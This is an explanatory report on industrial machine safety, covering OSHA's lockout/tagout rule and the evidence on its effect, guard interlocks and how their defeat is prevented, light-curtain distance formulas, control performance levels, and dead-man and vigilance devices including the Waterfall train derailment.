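Six other injured workers had tagged their equipment. The survey did not count people who used locks or tags and were not injured, so these figures do not show that tags fail three times as often as locks. For the same reason, the 78% figure describes how injuries happened but cannot give the risk of leaving a machine running. The bureau also warned against generalising from 25 states and four months to the whole country.

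Of 554 workers who answered a question about training, 340, or 61%, had received no instruction in lockout. One table in OSHA's notice gives 55% because it divides by 613 responses, and some workers ticked more than one kind of training. Fifteen of the trained workers were trained only after their accident. Among 183 who described the content of their instruction, 87% had learned when to lock out, but only 28% had learned to test the lockout, which makes it less surprising that both failed lockouts went untested. Without a comparison group of uninjured workers, these figures do not establish that training would have prevented the injuries.

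Records of deaths point the same way. Bulzacchelli and colleagues read OSHA's summaries of 592 fatal incidents in manufacturing between 1984 and 1997:

- In 58.8%, the worker had definitely not attempted lockout, and in another 9.3% probably not.
- In 5.2%, someone attempted lockout and made an error.
- In 1.2%, workers had used energy-control procedures and something mechanical failed.
- In the remaining 25.5%, the summary was unclear.

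The 592 incidents come from a search for the keyword "lockout". Successful lockouts leave no accident report, so shares of these incidents are not failure rates. Still, only seven involved a mechanical failure, and more would probably have done so if locks often broke or came off. It seems that locks are reliable but people frequently do not use them.

### Locks or tags

The most disputed question in the rulemaking was whether employers could use tags instead of locks. OSHA's 1988 proposal would have let them choose. The UAW had been pressing for a general rule since 1979, when it asked for an emergency standard and submitted summaries of 22 members' deaths. The union wanted locks, as did most commenters on the question.

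Their main argument was that a tag can only warn. People can ignore it through carelessness or haste, or deliberately pull it off. Dirt and weather can make it illegible or detach it, and it is useless to someone who cannot read it. Some commenters added that tags give people a false sense of security, and claimed that accidents were more common with tags than with no safeguard. An employee of Armco Steel testified that his company had replaced tags with locks after concluding that tags alone did not prevent accidents. Several commenters also feared that a rule permitting tags would undo protections that unions had already negotiated with employers.

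One company that relied on tags reported that its employees had worked more than 488 million hours between January 1980 and September 1988 with 130 lost-time accidents, only one of them marginally related to tagout. In that accident, heat passed through a closed and tagged valve, and there was no second valve to stop it. The company attributed its success to good procedures, careful training and accountability, and had made discipline mandatory for anyone who violated a tag. It believed that adding locks would not have made anyone safer.

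This impressive record is weak evidence about tags. At 2,000 hours a year, 488 million hours is the work of about 28,000 full-time employees over the period, with about 15 lost-time accidents a year from all causes. A company with so few accidents is probably unusual in many ways. OSHA estimated that failures to control hazardous energy cause about 2% of non-fatal accidents in general industry, and 2% of 130 is 2.6. A company expected to have 2.6 such accidents would have one or none by chance about a quarter of the time, so the share of this company's accidents that involved energy control was not remarkable. Its low total was remarkable, but the company did not report how many jobs it had done under tags.

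The evidence against tags was also weak. NIOSH had submitted a draft study of 339 accidents in Ohio in 1983, which indicated that the companies involved used tagout. OSHA declined to draw conclusions from it because the draft did not establish whether a tag was in place when each accident happened. Other commenters pointed out that nobody had data on accidents that happened while a machine was tagged.

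OSHA accepted that tags could work. It found that the electric utilities and chemical plants with successful tag systems had four things in common: detailed procedures, extensive training, regular reinforcement of that training, and discipline for workers and supervisors who broke the rules. It considered discipline the most critical and the hardest to write into a regulation. A lock depends less on discipline because nobody can remove it by accident, and removing it without the key takes force.

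The UAW's own data also supported OSHA's view that the choice of device was only part of the problem. Among 72 members' deaths between 1973 and 1988, the union found inadequate training in 49, inadequate procedures in 50, and adequate but unenforced procedures in 19. Some deaths fell into more than one group.

Under OSHA's final rule, an employer must use a lock on any switch or valve that can take one, unless the employer can demonstrate that tagout is equally safe. A valve counts as lockable if a chain and padlock will hold it, even if it has no hole for a lock. If a device cannot take a lock without being rebuilt or replaced, the employer may use a tag. But since January 1990, the rule has required isolating devices that accept locks on all new machines and all machines that undergo major repair or modification. OSHA estimated that about 90% of electrical disconnect switches were already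 lockable, so most of the devices that could not take a lock would be valves.

To prove that a tag is as safe as a lock, an employer must follow all the tagging provisions and consider an additional safeguard, such as removing part of the isolating circuit, blocking the switch, opening a second disconnect or removing the valve handle. These are all physical changes, so in effect OSHA was willing to treat a tag as equal to a lock once something other than the tag made the machine harder to start.

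### The rule in court

The UAW and the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), an employers' group, both sued. The UAW argued that the law required OSHA to choose the most protective feasible standard. NAM argued that the law gave OSHA so little guidance on safety rules that it unconstitutionally handed the agency Congress's power to legislate. The constitutional limit on such transfers is called the nondelegation doctrine.

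In *International Union, UAW v. OSHA* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments but did not accept OSHA's position either. Judge Stephen Williams agreed with OSHA that the "most protective" requirement applied to toxic materials and similar hidden hazards, and that saw blades and conveyors were not hidden. That left only a vague requirement that safety rules be "reasonably necessary or appropriate". OSHA read this to mean that once it had found a significant risk, it could do nothing, demand precautions that took an industry "to the verge of economic ruin", or choose anything in between. The court thought so much freedom over all of American industry would raise a serious constitutional problem. It believed a narrower reading was possible and sent the rule back to OSHA.

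OSHA had to explain what limits its power to set safety standards, why it preferred locks to tags, and why the rule should apply across general industry. It replied in March 1993 with *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout); Supplemental Statement of Reasons*. It argued that programmes based on locks are "less susceptible to human error" than those based on tags and can therefore be expected to save more lives. It left the rule unchanged.

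The case returned to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled in October 1994 in *International Union, UAW v. OSHA*. This time the UAW was on OSHA's side. The court held that OSHA's new reading of its powers was consistent with the nondelegation doctrine and that its explanations on the other disputed points were adequate, according to a summary by OSHRC, the independent commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA's penalties.

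OSHA won by arguing from how locks and tags work. Neither OSHA nor its opponents had a measured difference in injuries between the two. The same reasoning supports the upper levels of the hierarchy of controls. It seems a sound basis for choosing a lock over a tag on the same switch, but it gives no estimate of how many lives that choice saves.

### Routine jams and "unexpected" starts

Some of the work that injures people is outside the lockout rule or is a borderline case. The rule does not cover normal production, because separate rules on machine guarding apply. It does cover servicing during production if the worker has to remove or bypass a guard, or put any part of the body where the machine does its work or into another danger zone.

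In OSHA's table saw example, a worker who adjusts a piece of wood with the guard in place is engaged in production. If the wood jams against the blade and the worker has to reach past the guard to free it, that is servicing, even during a production run. The lockout rule then applies, unless the worker can free the wood without being exposed, for instance with a special tool that keeps hands away from the blade.

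Employers also need not lock out machines for minor servicing during production, such as small adjustments and tool changes, if the tasks are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures give effective protection. Without this exception, a worker might have to lock out a machine dozens of times a shift for adjustments that take seconds, and would very likely stop locking it out.

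Frequent tasks account for much of the danger. In the Ohio accidents, 230 of the 329 machines whose state was recorded were in production mode. Clearing ten jams a shift from a press is routine and repetitive, so an employer will be tempted to call it minor. But the exception also depends on the alternative protection. A reliable interlocked guard or a hook that keeps the operator's hand out of the die might qualify, but a warning sign would not. If someone has bypassed the interlock, the employer can no longer justify not locking out, and the operator has neither lockout nor a working guard.

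Another gap in the rule comes from the word "unexpected". The rule covers machines whose unexpected start-up could hurt someone. OSHA penalised General Motors (GM) for failing to lock out machines at its Delco Chassis Division. GM replied that these machines could not start unexpectedly, because restarting them took several steps, and delays and warning signals would alert anyone working inside. OSHRC agreed in 1995, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld its decision in 1996. Under the court's reading, a start-up is not unexpected if the worker has warning of it and time to get clear.

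This is a reasonable reading of the word, and GM's design had safety value. One of the deaths in OSHA's 1989 notice happened when someone dusting a control room knocked a toggle switch, which closed the door of an asphalt mixer on a colleague's head. A restart that took several deliberate steps would probably have prevented it. But a warning protects workers less well than a lock, which requires no action from them once it is on. Someone lying under a conveyor with both arms in the mechanism may hear the warning and still not get out in time.

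OSHA proposed in 2016 to delete "unexpected" from the rule, which would have removed the basis for the Delco decision. It dropped the proposal in 2019.

### Deaths before and after the rule

When OSHA issued the rule, it forecast that the rule would prevent 122 deaths, 28,400 injuries serious enough to cause lost workdays and 31,900 lesser injuries a year. To estimate the deaths prevented, OSHA extrapolated from samples of patchy accident reports that failures to control hazardous energy caused 7.1% of deaths in general industry, or about 144 a year. It then assumed, as a matter of judgement, that the rule would prevent 85% of them.

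OSHA's review a decade later, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2000), concluded that the rule had reduced deaths in the car and steel industries by "20% to 55%" and should continue unchanged. That range combines a yearly rate with a total. The UAW reported a 20% yearly fall for 1989 to 1997, which compounds to about 83% over eight years. The United Steelworkers reported a total fall of 55% over seven years at ten steel companies, or about 11% a year.

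It is much less clear that the rule caused them. The car industry figures covered only the years after the rule, so we cannot tell from them whether deaths were already falling. The steel figures gave energy-related deaths only as a proportion of all deaths. Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007) raised both objections in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy*. OSHA's review also cited a study that compared 157 injured wood-product workers in Maine with 251 uninjured ones. The injured workers were three times less likely to work somewhere with a lockout programme. Companies with such programmes may well be more careful in other ways, and OSHA acknowledged that the study found only an association.

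The 2007 analysis used a stronger design. It compared national trends from 1980 to 2001 in deaths that the rule could have prevented and deaths that it could not. No death code identifies a failed lockout, so the analysis used all machinery deaths in manufacturing as a stand-in for the preventable ones. The rate of these deaths rose by 0.15% a year in the 1980s, then fell by 4.59% a year from 1990. That fall is consistent with the rule having worked, but does not by itself show that it did.

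Construction, however, which the rule did not cover, showed almost the same pattern. Machinery deaths there fell by 1.08% a year in the 1980s and by 4.53% a year from 1990. After adjusting for changes in the workforce and the economy, Bulzacchelli and colleagues estimated that the rule was followed by an increase of 0.05 deaths per 100,000 full-time production workers, or about seven deaths a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.25, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

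OSHA's forecast implied 64 to 113 fewer machinery deaths a year in manufacturing, out of about 175 before the rule. Bulzacchelli and colleagues put their chance of detecting a fall of that size at between 50% and 80%. Their confidence interval, which is more informative, runs from about 20 fewer deaths a year to about 35 more when converted at the same rate as their estimate. If their model is right, the rule's effect was probably between a modest benefit and a modest harm, and a benefit as large as the forecast is unlikely. The model could be wrong, since it uses only 22 yearly figures to separate the rule's effect from that of everything else that changed around 1990.

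The rule could have had a weak effect even if locks work, because the study measured the effect of the government requiring lockout, which depends on how many employers changed their practices. Some had adopted lockout voluntarily years earlier, and others ignored the rule. The records of fatal incidents fit this explanation. Among the deaths that Bulzacchelli and colleagues reviewed, workers had definitely not attempted lockout in 59.6% of incidents before the rule took effect and in 57.2% afterwards.

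OSHA's 2000 review reported substantial non-compliance and placed the rule among the five that its inspectors most often found employers violating. *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2016) described it as consistently among the most cited in manufacturing. In the year to September 2017 it ranked fifth across all industries, with 2,796 citations from 1,617 inspections and penalties of about $15 million, according to the trade magazine ISHN. These counts depend on where inspectors go, so they do not measure how many employers comply. The most common failings were having no energy-control programme, having no written procedures and not providing locks and other hardware, so workers in those companies could not have followed the full procedure.

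OSHA's forecast has since been restated as fact. ISHN's *OSHA The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout) 1910.147* (2017) states that compliance with the rule prevents an estimated 120 deaths a year, which is close to what OSHA predicted in 1989, before the rule took effect.

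## How interlocks and presence-sensing devices work

An interlock on a guard protects workers without their having to decide to use it for each job, as they must with a padlock. Presence-sensing devices, such as light curtains, do the same without a door by stopping the machine when a hand or body enters a monitored area.

Interlocks are most useful for the short, frequent interventions in which workers seldom lock out the machine. They do not replace lockout for longer work inside a machine, because most of them act through the control circuit and leave the power supply connected.

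### From the guard to the motor

Consider an industrial mixer like the ribbon blender in the previous section, and suppose it has a hinged lid with an interlock. When someone lifts the lid, the following happens:

1. The lid moves an actuator, the part that conveys the lid's position to the switch. Here it is a cam, a shaped piece of metal on the hinge.
2. The cam pushes in the plunger of a position switch, and the plunger separates two electrical contacts.
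3. The safety logic, which is a special relay or programmable controller, no longer receives current through those contacts and switches off its outputs.
4. Those outputs had been holding a contactor closed. A contactor is a heavy, electrically operated switch in the motor's supply. Without a current to hold it, a spring opens it and the motor loses power.
5. The blades slow down and stop.

The chain fails safe if it loses current, but cutting off the motor is not always enough to stop the machine. On the hydraulic press in the previous section, the safety logic would also have to shut the valves that feed the cylinder, because the accumulator could still drive the slide after the pump stopped.

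ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on guards, and its current edition dates from 2024. It covers the guard, the actuator and the switch. Other standards, including ISO 13849-1, cover how the signal is processed.

### Contacts that the guard forces open

The simplest position switch has a plunger that the closed lid holds down, which keeps the contacts together. When the lid opens, a spring pushes the plunger out and the contacts separate. If the spring breaks, dirt jams the plunger, or the contacts weld together, the circuit stays closed and the blades keep turning with the lid open. The switch is also easy to defeat by taping the plunger down.

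Reversing the arrangement, as on the mixer, removes most of these problems. The cam pushes the plunger in only when the lid opens, and a rigid link inside the switch then forces the contacts apart. ISO 14119 uses the term direct mechanical action when the movement of one part inevitably moves the next, through contact or rigid pieces, and direct opening action when the contacts separate without relying on a spring. The person lifting the lid supplies the force, which can break a light weld between the contacts. Taping down the plunger now stops the mixer instead of letting it run with the lid open.

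With this design, if the cam falls off or the switch's bracket bends away from it, nothing pushes the plunger and the mixer can run with the lid open. Designers therefore often fit one switch of each kind. A missing cam or lid releases the spring-operated switch, and the forced switch still works if the other one's spring breaks. ISO 14119 includes examples of this pairing as a protection against common-cause failure, in which a single event disables both switches.

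### When the machine coasts

Heavy blades keep moving after the power is cut. Suppose they take 8 seconds to stop and lie 800 mm below the lid (both figures are invented). A hand moving at 2 metres a second reaches them in 0.4 seconds. An interlock that only cuts the power when the lid opens would therefore not protect the operator, even if it worked perfectly.

Guard locking solves this by holding the lid shut until the blades have stopped. ISO 14119 requires that the machine cannot run until the guard is closed and locked, that the guard stays locked until the risk has passed, and that closing and locking the guard does not by itself start the machine. The control system can release the lock after a fixed time or when a sensor detects standstill. A timer is cheaper, but it will release the lock too early if the brake wears and the blades take longer to stop.

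The choice of guard lock depends partly on what should happen when the power fails. If a spring locks the bolt and an electromagnet withdraws it, the guard stays locked, which protects people outside from coasting blades but may trap someone inside. If an electromagnet alone holds the guard shut, the guard comes free while the machine may still be moving. For guards that people can walk through, ISO 14119 therefore provides for an escape release that a trapped person can work from the inside. It also covers an emergency release for rescuers outside and an auxiliary release for use when the lock fails.

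In a large enclosure, someone can close the door on a colleague who is still inside. The interlock detects only that the door is closed, so the machine can then be started. To prevent this, a device can let each person who enters padlock the interlock so that the door cannot close. Like lockout, this works only if people remember to do it.

### Five types of interlock and how easily people defeat them

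Older accounts of ISO 14119 list four types of interlocking device. The 2024 edition adds a fifth, trapped-key devices. The types differ in whether the actuator touches the switch and whether the actuator is coded, meaning made to operate a particular switch. The last column is a general assessment, since much depends on how the manufacturer mounts the device.

| Type | How it works | Example | How easily people can defeat it |
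|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contact, uncoded | Cam or hinge switch | Easy if a spring-operated plunger is within reach; harder if the guard forces the contacts open and the switch is hidden |
| 2 | Contact, coded | Metal tongue on the door that enters a slot in the switch | Easy with a spare tongue |
| 3 | No contact, uncoded | Proximity switch that responds to metal | Easy with a suitable piece of metal |
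| 4 | No contact, coded | Electronic (RFID) tag read by a sensor | Fairly easy with common codes; hard with a unique code and a tag that cannot be unscrewed |
| 5 | Trapped key | Key that fits both the power switch and the door | Hard unless someone has a spare key |

A low-level coded actuator has 1 to 9 possible codes, a medium-level one has 10 to 1,000 and a high-level one has more than 1,000. In a factory with 20 doors and nine codes, at least three doors must share a code, so a tag or tongue from one will work on the others. With thousands of codes, a part taken from another door or from the storeroom is very unlikely to work.

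Coding is meant to stop people from defeating a safety door switch with a replacement actuator, which makes the interlock signal a closed door even when the door is open. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, a page by the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, has a photograph of a switch defeated this way. High-level coding makes this difficult, but someone can still unscrew the correct tag and fix it next to the sensor. ISO 14119 counts that as foreseeable defeat, since its definition includes removing switches or actuators with screwdrivers, wrenches, hexagon keys or pliers, as well as using coins, tape, string and wire. Coding therefore has to be combined with fixings that people cannot easily undo, but neither prevents an electrician from bridging the wires in the control cabinet.

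Dust matters as well as resistance to defeat when choosing a type of interlock. It can clog the slot of a tongue switch or the lock of a trapped-key device, a problem ISO 14119 covers in a separate clause. A sealed sensor might be more reliable in a flour mill.

### Two channels and monitoring

A single switch, wire or contactor can fail in a way that leaves the mixer running with its lid open. Machines that could cause serious injuries therefore often have two channels, which are separate paths from the guard to the power, and either one can stop the machine. Each channel has its own switch contacts and contactor, and the motor's current has to pass through both contactors. If one contactor welds shut, the other still cuts off the motor.

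Without monitoring, however, nobody would notice that the first contactor had welded. The mixer would stop normally each time someone lifted the lid, until the second contactor failed too. Monitoring finds the first fault while the second channel still works. The safety logic compares the two switch signals each time the lid moves. It also checks a small auxiliary contact on each contactor, which cannot close if the main contacts have welded. If the switch signals disagree or an auxiliary contact fails to close, the logic blocks the next start.

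An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose each channel has a dangerous fault once in 100 years on average, and the machine runs for 20 years without repair:

- With one channel, the chance that it fails at some point is about 18%.
- With two unmonitored channels, the chance that both fail is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%.
- With two channels that the logic checks once a day, both must fail on the same day. The chance of that in 20 years is about 1 in 180,000.

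The last figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the channels fail independently. Water in a shared housing or a voltage surge can disable both at once. If only 2% of faults affect both channels, the chance of losing both in 20 years is about 0.4%, or 1 in 250. Shared causes then account for nearly all the remaining risk. Using two different kinds of switch reduces that risk more than checking more often, which has almost no effect on it.

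### How switches in series hide a fault

On machines with several doors, manufacturers often save wiring by connecting the door switches in series, so that opening any door interrupts both channels to the same safety relay. This wiring can undo the benefit of monitoring.

Suppose a contact in the first channel of door A sticks closed. When someone opens door A, the second channel stops the machine. The relay still receives current through the first channel, so it detects a mismatch and blocks a restart. The operator, who doesn't know why the machine won't start, opens and closes door B. This interrupts both channels and restores them together, which clears the fault in the relay. The machine starts again with the contact still stuck.

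Engineers call this fault masking. Door A now depends on a single contact, and if that one also sticks, opening door A will no longer stop the machine. Masking is more likely when more doors share a circuit and when people open them more often. It can also happen when nobody is trying to clear a fault, for example when someone opens door B while door A is still open.

The 2024 edition of ISO 14119 moved the method for evaluating fault masking from a separate technical report into a mandatory annex. The annex covers switch contacts without built-in electronics. A manufacturer can avoid fault masking by wiring each door to its own input, or by using electronic sensors that test themselves and keep their outputs off after a fault, whatever happens at the other doors.

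### Trapped keys

In a trapped-key system, the order of operations is built into the locks. French railways used such locks in the 1890s to control the switching of tracks, and power companies later adopted them for high-voltage equipment. On the mixer, replacing the lid with a walk-in enclosure, the sequence would run like this:

1. While the mixer has power, the main switch holds a key that nobody can remove.
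2. The technician turns the switch off. She can now take out the key, and without it the switch stays off.
3. She uses the key to unlock the enclosure door. The door lock traps the key for as long as the door is open.
4. The door lock also releases a second key, the personnel key, which she takes inside with her.
5. When she has finished, she returns the personnel key and locks the door. Only then does the first key come free, and she needs it to turn the power back on.

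The main advantage of a trapped-key interlock over lockout is that a worker cannot skip isolation, because the key to the door stays in the power switch until the power is off. For blades that coast, the designer can add a lock that releases the key only after a delay. If there are several doors, a key exchange unit traps the key from the power switch and releases one key for each door. It holds the first key until all the door keys are back, much like the group lockbox in the previous section.

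The technician still has to keep the personnel key with her, and a colleague who follows her in without his own key is relying on hers. The system also fails if spare keys are available. ISO 14119 treats uncontrolled spare and master keys as readily available means of defeat, in the same category as tape and wire, and sets requirements for copying keys. Trapped keys are also slow to use, since someone has to walk from the switch to the door and back, so they suit a weekly repair much better than clearing ten jams a shift.

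### Two-hand controls

A press operator who loads sheets by hand needs access to the die on every cycle, so a locked door would be inconvenient. A two-hand control protects her by keeping both hands away from the die. She has to press two buttons to start the stroke and hold them down during the dangerous part. If she releases either one too early, the slide stops.

The common industrial two-hand control requires the operator to press both buttons within half a second of each other and to release both before the next stroke. This prevents her from taping one button down and working with one hand free. Manufacturers also space or cover the buttons so that she cannot press both with one hand, or one of them with an elbow.

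The buttons of a two-hand control must be far enough from the die that the operator cannot let go and reach it before the slide stops. If the slide takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 600 mm in that time. The calculated distance no longer holds if someone moves the buttons closer, so ISO 13855, the international standard on where to place safeguards, does not apply to two-hand controls that can be moved closer without tools.

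Two-hand controls protect only the person pressing the buttons, whereas a light curtain also protects a colleague who reaches in to straighten the sheet.

### Light curtains and the separation formula

A light curtain has a column of infrared transmitters on one side of an opening and a column of receivers on the other. When a hand interrupts a beam, the safety logic stops the machine. The curtain is faster to use than a guard because the operator can load the machine without opening anything, but it cannot stop fragments thrown from the machine. It also cannot protect the operator of a press that has to complete its stroke once started, as some older mechanical presses do.

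The curtain has to be far enough from the die for the slide to stop before the hand arrives. Engineers have long calculated this distance with the formula

S = K × T + C

S is the separation distance in millimetres, and K is the speed of the approaching body or hand in millimetres per second. T is the time from when the beam is interrupted until the danger has ended. C is an allowance for how far a hand can get through the curtain before it is detected, which depends on the beam spacing.

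Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the rules for the approach speed, K, and the total stopping time, T. K is 2,000 mm/s for a hand and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. If the hand speed gives a minimum distance, S, above 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s, but the result must not go below 500 mm. S must never be less than 100 mm. T includes the safety system's response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. An engineer who measures T uses the highest of ten measurements.

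Suppose a press takes 0.3 seconds to stop, including the response of the curtain, and the curtain can detect any object at least 30 mm thick. For curtains this fine, the allowance is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. The first calculation gives

S = 2,000 × 0.3 + 128 = 728 mm

This is above 500 mm, so the engineer may use the lower speed:

S = 1,600 × 0.3 + 128 = 608 mm

The curtain must be at least 608 mm from the die.

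The current edition of ISO 13855, published in November 2024, replaces the formula with S = K × T + D_DS + Z. D_DS is the farthest a person can reach through, over or under the curtain before it responds. Z covers additional uncertainties, such as measurement errors or a weakening brake. If fixed panels close off the space above and below the curtain and no extra uncertainty applies, D_DS is 128 mm, Z is zero and the distance is still 608 mm. If a gap above the curtain let someone reach 400 mm towards the die undetected, the distance would rise to 1,600 × 0.3 + 400 = 880 mm.

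The old edition already covered reaching over. It did not properly cover reaching under, according to Markus Erdorf of the sensor manufacturer Leuze, interviewed in Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025). The edition limited only the height of the lowest beam, so a person could easily put a hand or an arm beneath it.

Z matters more for cameras and laser scanners, which locate people less precisely than a fixed row of beams does. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) works out the distance for a robot watched by a sensor mounted above it, using walking speed, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and 50 mm for uncertainty about the person's position. Z also includes the size of the smallest object the sensor can reliably detect:

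| Smallest detectable object | Reach before detection | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

Increasing the sensor's resolution value from 55 to 70 mm adds almost half a metre to the required safety distance, because the coarser sensor can miss an outstretched arm, while the finer one detects the upper arm from the elbow. Going from 70 to 200 mm adds only 130 mm. A factory short of floor space would therefore gain a lot from a sensor that meets the 55 mm limit, but very little from one that just misses it.

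The formula depends on assumptions that may not hold. ISO 13855 describes its approach speeds as proven in practice, but it does not consider people who run, jump or fall, and it covers only people aged 14 and over. The machine's stopping time can also change. If the brake on the press wears and the stopping time rises from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the required distance becomes 768 mm. The curtain is then 160 mm too close, although the curtain itself has no fault to detect. Measuring the stopping time regularly reveals the problem.

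For openings that people can walk through, manufacturers use a few widely spaced beams. The new edition limits the gap between beams to 400 mm so that nobody can climb through. Erdorf gives a maximum height of 200 mm for the lowest beam, down from 300 mm, and a height of 900 mm for the top beam. Meeting these limits takes at least three beams. According to DGUV, the lowest beam in industrial settings may still be as high as 300 mm if a risk assessment shows that this is sufficient.

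Someone who has walked through such a grid no longer interrupts any beam, so the machine must stay stopped until someone presses a reset button that is out of reach from inside. The old edition only prohibited a reachable button, but the new one requires the designer to calculate the distance.

### Performance levels

An interlock or light curtain is only as dependable as the whole chain from the sensor to the contactor. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades this chain in five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) (ISO, 2010). A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safeguard from working when needed. A fault that stops the machine unnecessarily is a safe failure.

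| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time to a dangerous failure at the upper limit, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | About 1 year |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 years |
| e | Less than 0.1 | 1,140 years |

The designer chooses the required level based on how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm once something went wrong. A press that could crush a hand on every cycle would need level d or e.

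A safeguard built from components sold as "PL e" may not reach level e itself, because the PFH values of its parts add up. If the sensor, the logic and the contactors each have 0.04 dangerous failures per million hours, each would qualify for level e by itself. Together they have 0.12, so the complete safeguard only reaches level d.

To calculate the figure for each part, engineers combine how long components last before failing dangerously, the share of faults that monitoring detects, and the share that affects both channels. ISO 13849-1 offers a simplified method, and *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) shows how to apply the standard. ISO/TR 13849-3 (2026) offers a more exact method using Markov models, which represent the system as moving between states, such as "both channels working" and "one failed", at fixed rates. This assumption suits electronics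 better than parts that wear out, and ISO leaves users to verify that it holds for their system.

PFH describes control system failures and does not predict injuries, since an injury also requires an operator to be reaching in when the safeguard fails. It also excludes deliberate defeat. When someone puts a spare tongue in a door switch, no component has failed, so the calculated PFH stays the same. Designers following ISO 14119 address defeat separately, by reducing both the motivation and the opportunity for it.

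PFH covers dangerous failures but not bypassing, which can easily leave an operator unprotected for longer. A press that runs 220 eight-hour shifts a year, or 1,760 hours, with an interlock at the upper PFH limit of level d would have a dangerous failure about once in 570 years. Even if each failure went unnoticed for a full year, a pessimistic assumption, the operator would be without protection for an average of 0.18% of her working time. If she or a colleague bypasses the interlock for one shift a year, she is without it for 0.45% of the time, about two and a half times as much. Upgrading the controls from level d to level e would not reduce the time spent with the interlock bypassed.

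## Dead-man switches and vigilance devices

A dead-man switch requires the operator to hold a handle, lever or pedal in a set position for as long as the machine runs. If the operator lets go, as a train driver might after collapsing, the machine stops without anyone having to reach for a stop button. Interlocks and light curtains don't help when the danger comes from the operator's condition, because they detect only whether a guard is open or something has crossed a beam.

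A dead-man switch detects only force or position. Its designers infer from this that somebody is there, conscious and paying attention, each of which is harder to infer than the one before. A pedal that springs up is good evidence that no foot is on it, but one that stays down is weaker evidence that the driver is conscious and almost no evidence that he has noticed the red signal ahead.

### Handles, pedals and timed buttons

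On a walk-behind lawn mower, all that matters is where the user's hands are, and the dead-man control detects this fairly directly. The user has to squeeze a bar against the handle to keep the blade turning. US rules have required this control since 1982, and the blade must stop within three seconds of release. That protects someone who lets go and walks round to clear wet grass from the chute, but not someone who immediately reaches under the mower, since a hand moving at 2 metres a second, the speed used for placing light curtains, could travel 6 metres in that time. Strapping the bar to the handle defeats the control altogether.

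On a steam locomotive, the fireman could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. Drivers of electric trams and underground trains often worked alone in the cab, so manufacturers fitted a controller handle that sprang up when the driver let go, cutting the power and applying the brakes. Other manufacturers used a pedal, which left both hands free.

If a handle or pedal only has to be pressed down, a collapsing driver may fall on it and keep the machine running. A three-position control reduces this risk by allowing the machine to run only in the middle position, so either pressing too hard or letting go stops it.

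Robot technicians use a handheld version called an enabling switch. A technician teaching a robot a new movement may have to stand inside its enclosure with the door interlock suspended. The robot can then move, usually at reduced speed, only while she squeezes the switch lightly. If the arm swings towards her and she drops the switch or clenches it in fright, the robot stops. Loosening a clenched hand back to a light squeeze does not restart it. A colleague who joins her inside needs his own switch, because hers responds only to her hand.

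None of these controls requires the operator to do anything new once the switch is in position. A vigilance device does, by stopping the train unless the driver acts or responds within a set time. A freight locomotive described in ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, had a typical one. When the driver worked alone, the cycle ran as follows:

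1. For 40 seconds after the driver's last action, nothing happens.
2. A warning light comes on for 10 seconds.
3. A buzzer joins the light for another 10 seconds.
4. If the driver still hasn't pressed the acknowledgement button, the brakes stop the train.

Moving the throttle or brake restarted this device's 40-second timer, so a busy driver seldom saw the light. Some other vigilance devices vary the interval at random or shorten it as the train speeds up.

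A collapsed driver cannot press the button, so this device applies the brakes after 60 seconds, during which a train at 72 km/h covers 1.2 km. A shorter cycle would stop the train sooner but require the driver to press the button more often. With the current cycle, a driver who touches no other controls and answers the light after about five seconds presses the button every 45 seconds, or 160 times in two hours.

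The table lists what each control detects, what its designers infer from that, and what else can produce the same signal.

| Control | What it detects | What designers infer | What else gives the same signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn-mower bar | Bar held against the handle | Hands are away from the blade | A strap |
| Dead-man pedal | Foot force within a range | The driver is conscious | Limp legs or a wedged stick |
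| Enabling switch | Light grip | The technician is in control | A clamp set to the middle position |
| Timed vigilance device | Button pressed in time | The driver is awake and alert | An automatic response |
| Task-linked vigilance device | Button pressed or controls moved in time | The driver is driving attentively | Habitual movements |

### The Waterfall derailment

On 31 January 2003, a train carrying 47 passengers, a driver and a guard left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. About a minute and a half later, it entered a curve at 117 km/h. The speed limit was 60 km/h, and the train could have stayed upright at up to about 110 km/h. All four carriages rolled over, and the first two hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

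The driver pulled out of the station normally, then applied full power at a point where drivers usually rely largely on the downhill slope, and he never shut it off. Investigators found nothing wrong with the track, the motors or the brakes. According to NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the driver had very probably become incapacitated, and the forensic pathologist found severely narrowed arteries. The Special Commission of Inquiry into the accident was more definite, according to Research Data Australia's summary of its findings. It found that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the dead-man pedal in position.

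The train was a Tangara, a model in service since 1988. It had two dead-man controls, and the driver could use either or both. He could hold a pedal in the middle of its three positions, or twist and hold the power lever. Having two controls made the train more comfortable to drive but no safer, because the brakes came on only if he released both. In the two-channel interlocks described in the previous section, by contrast, either channel can stop the machine.

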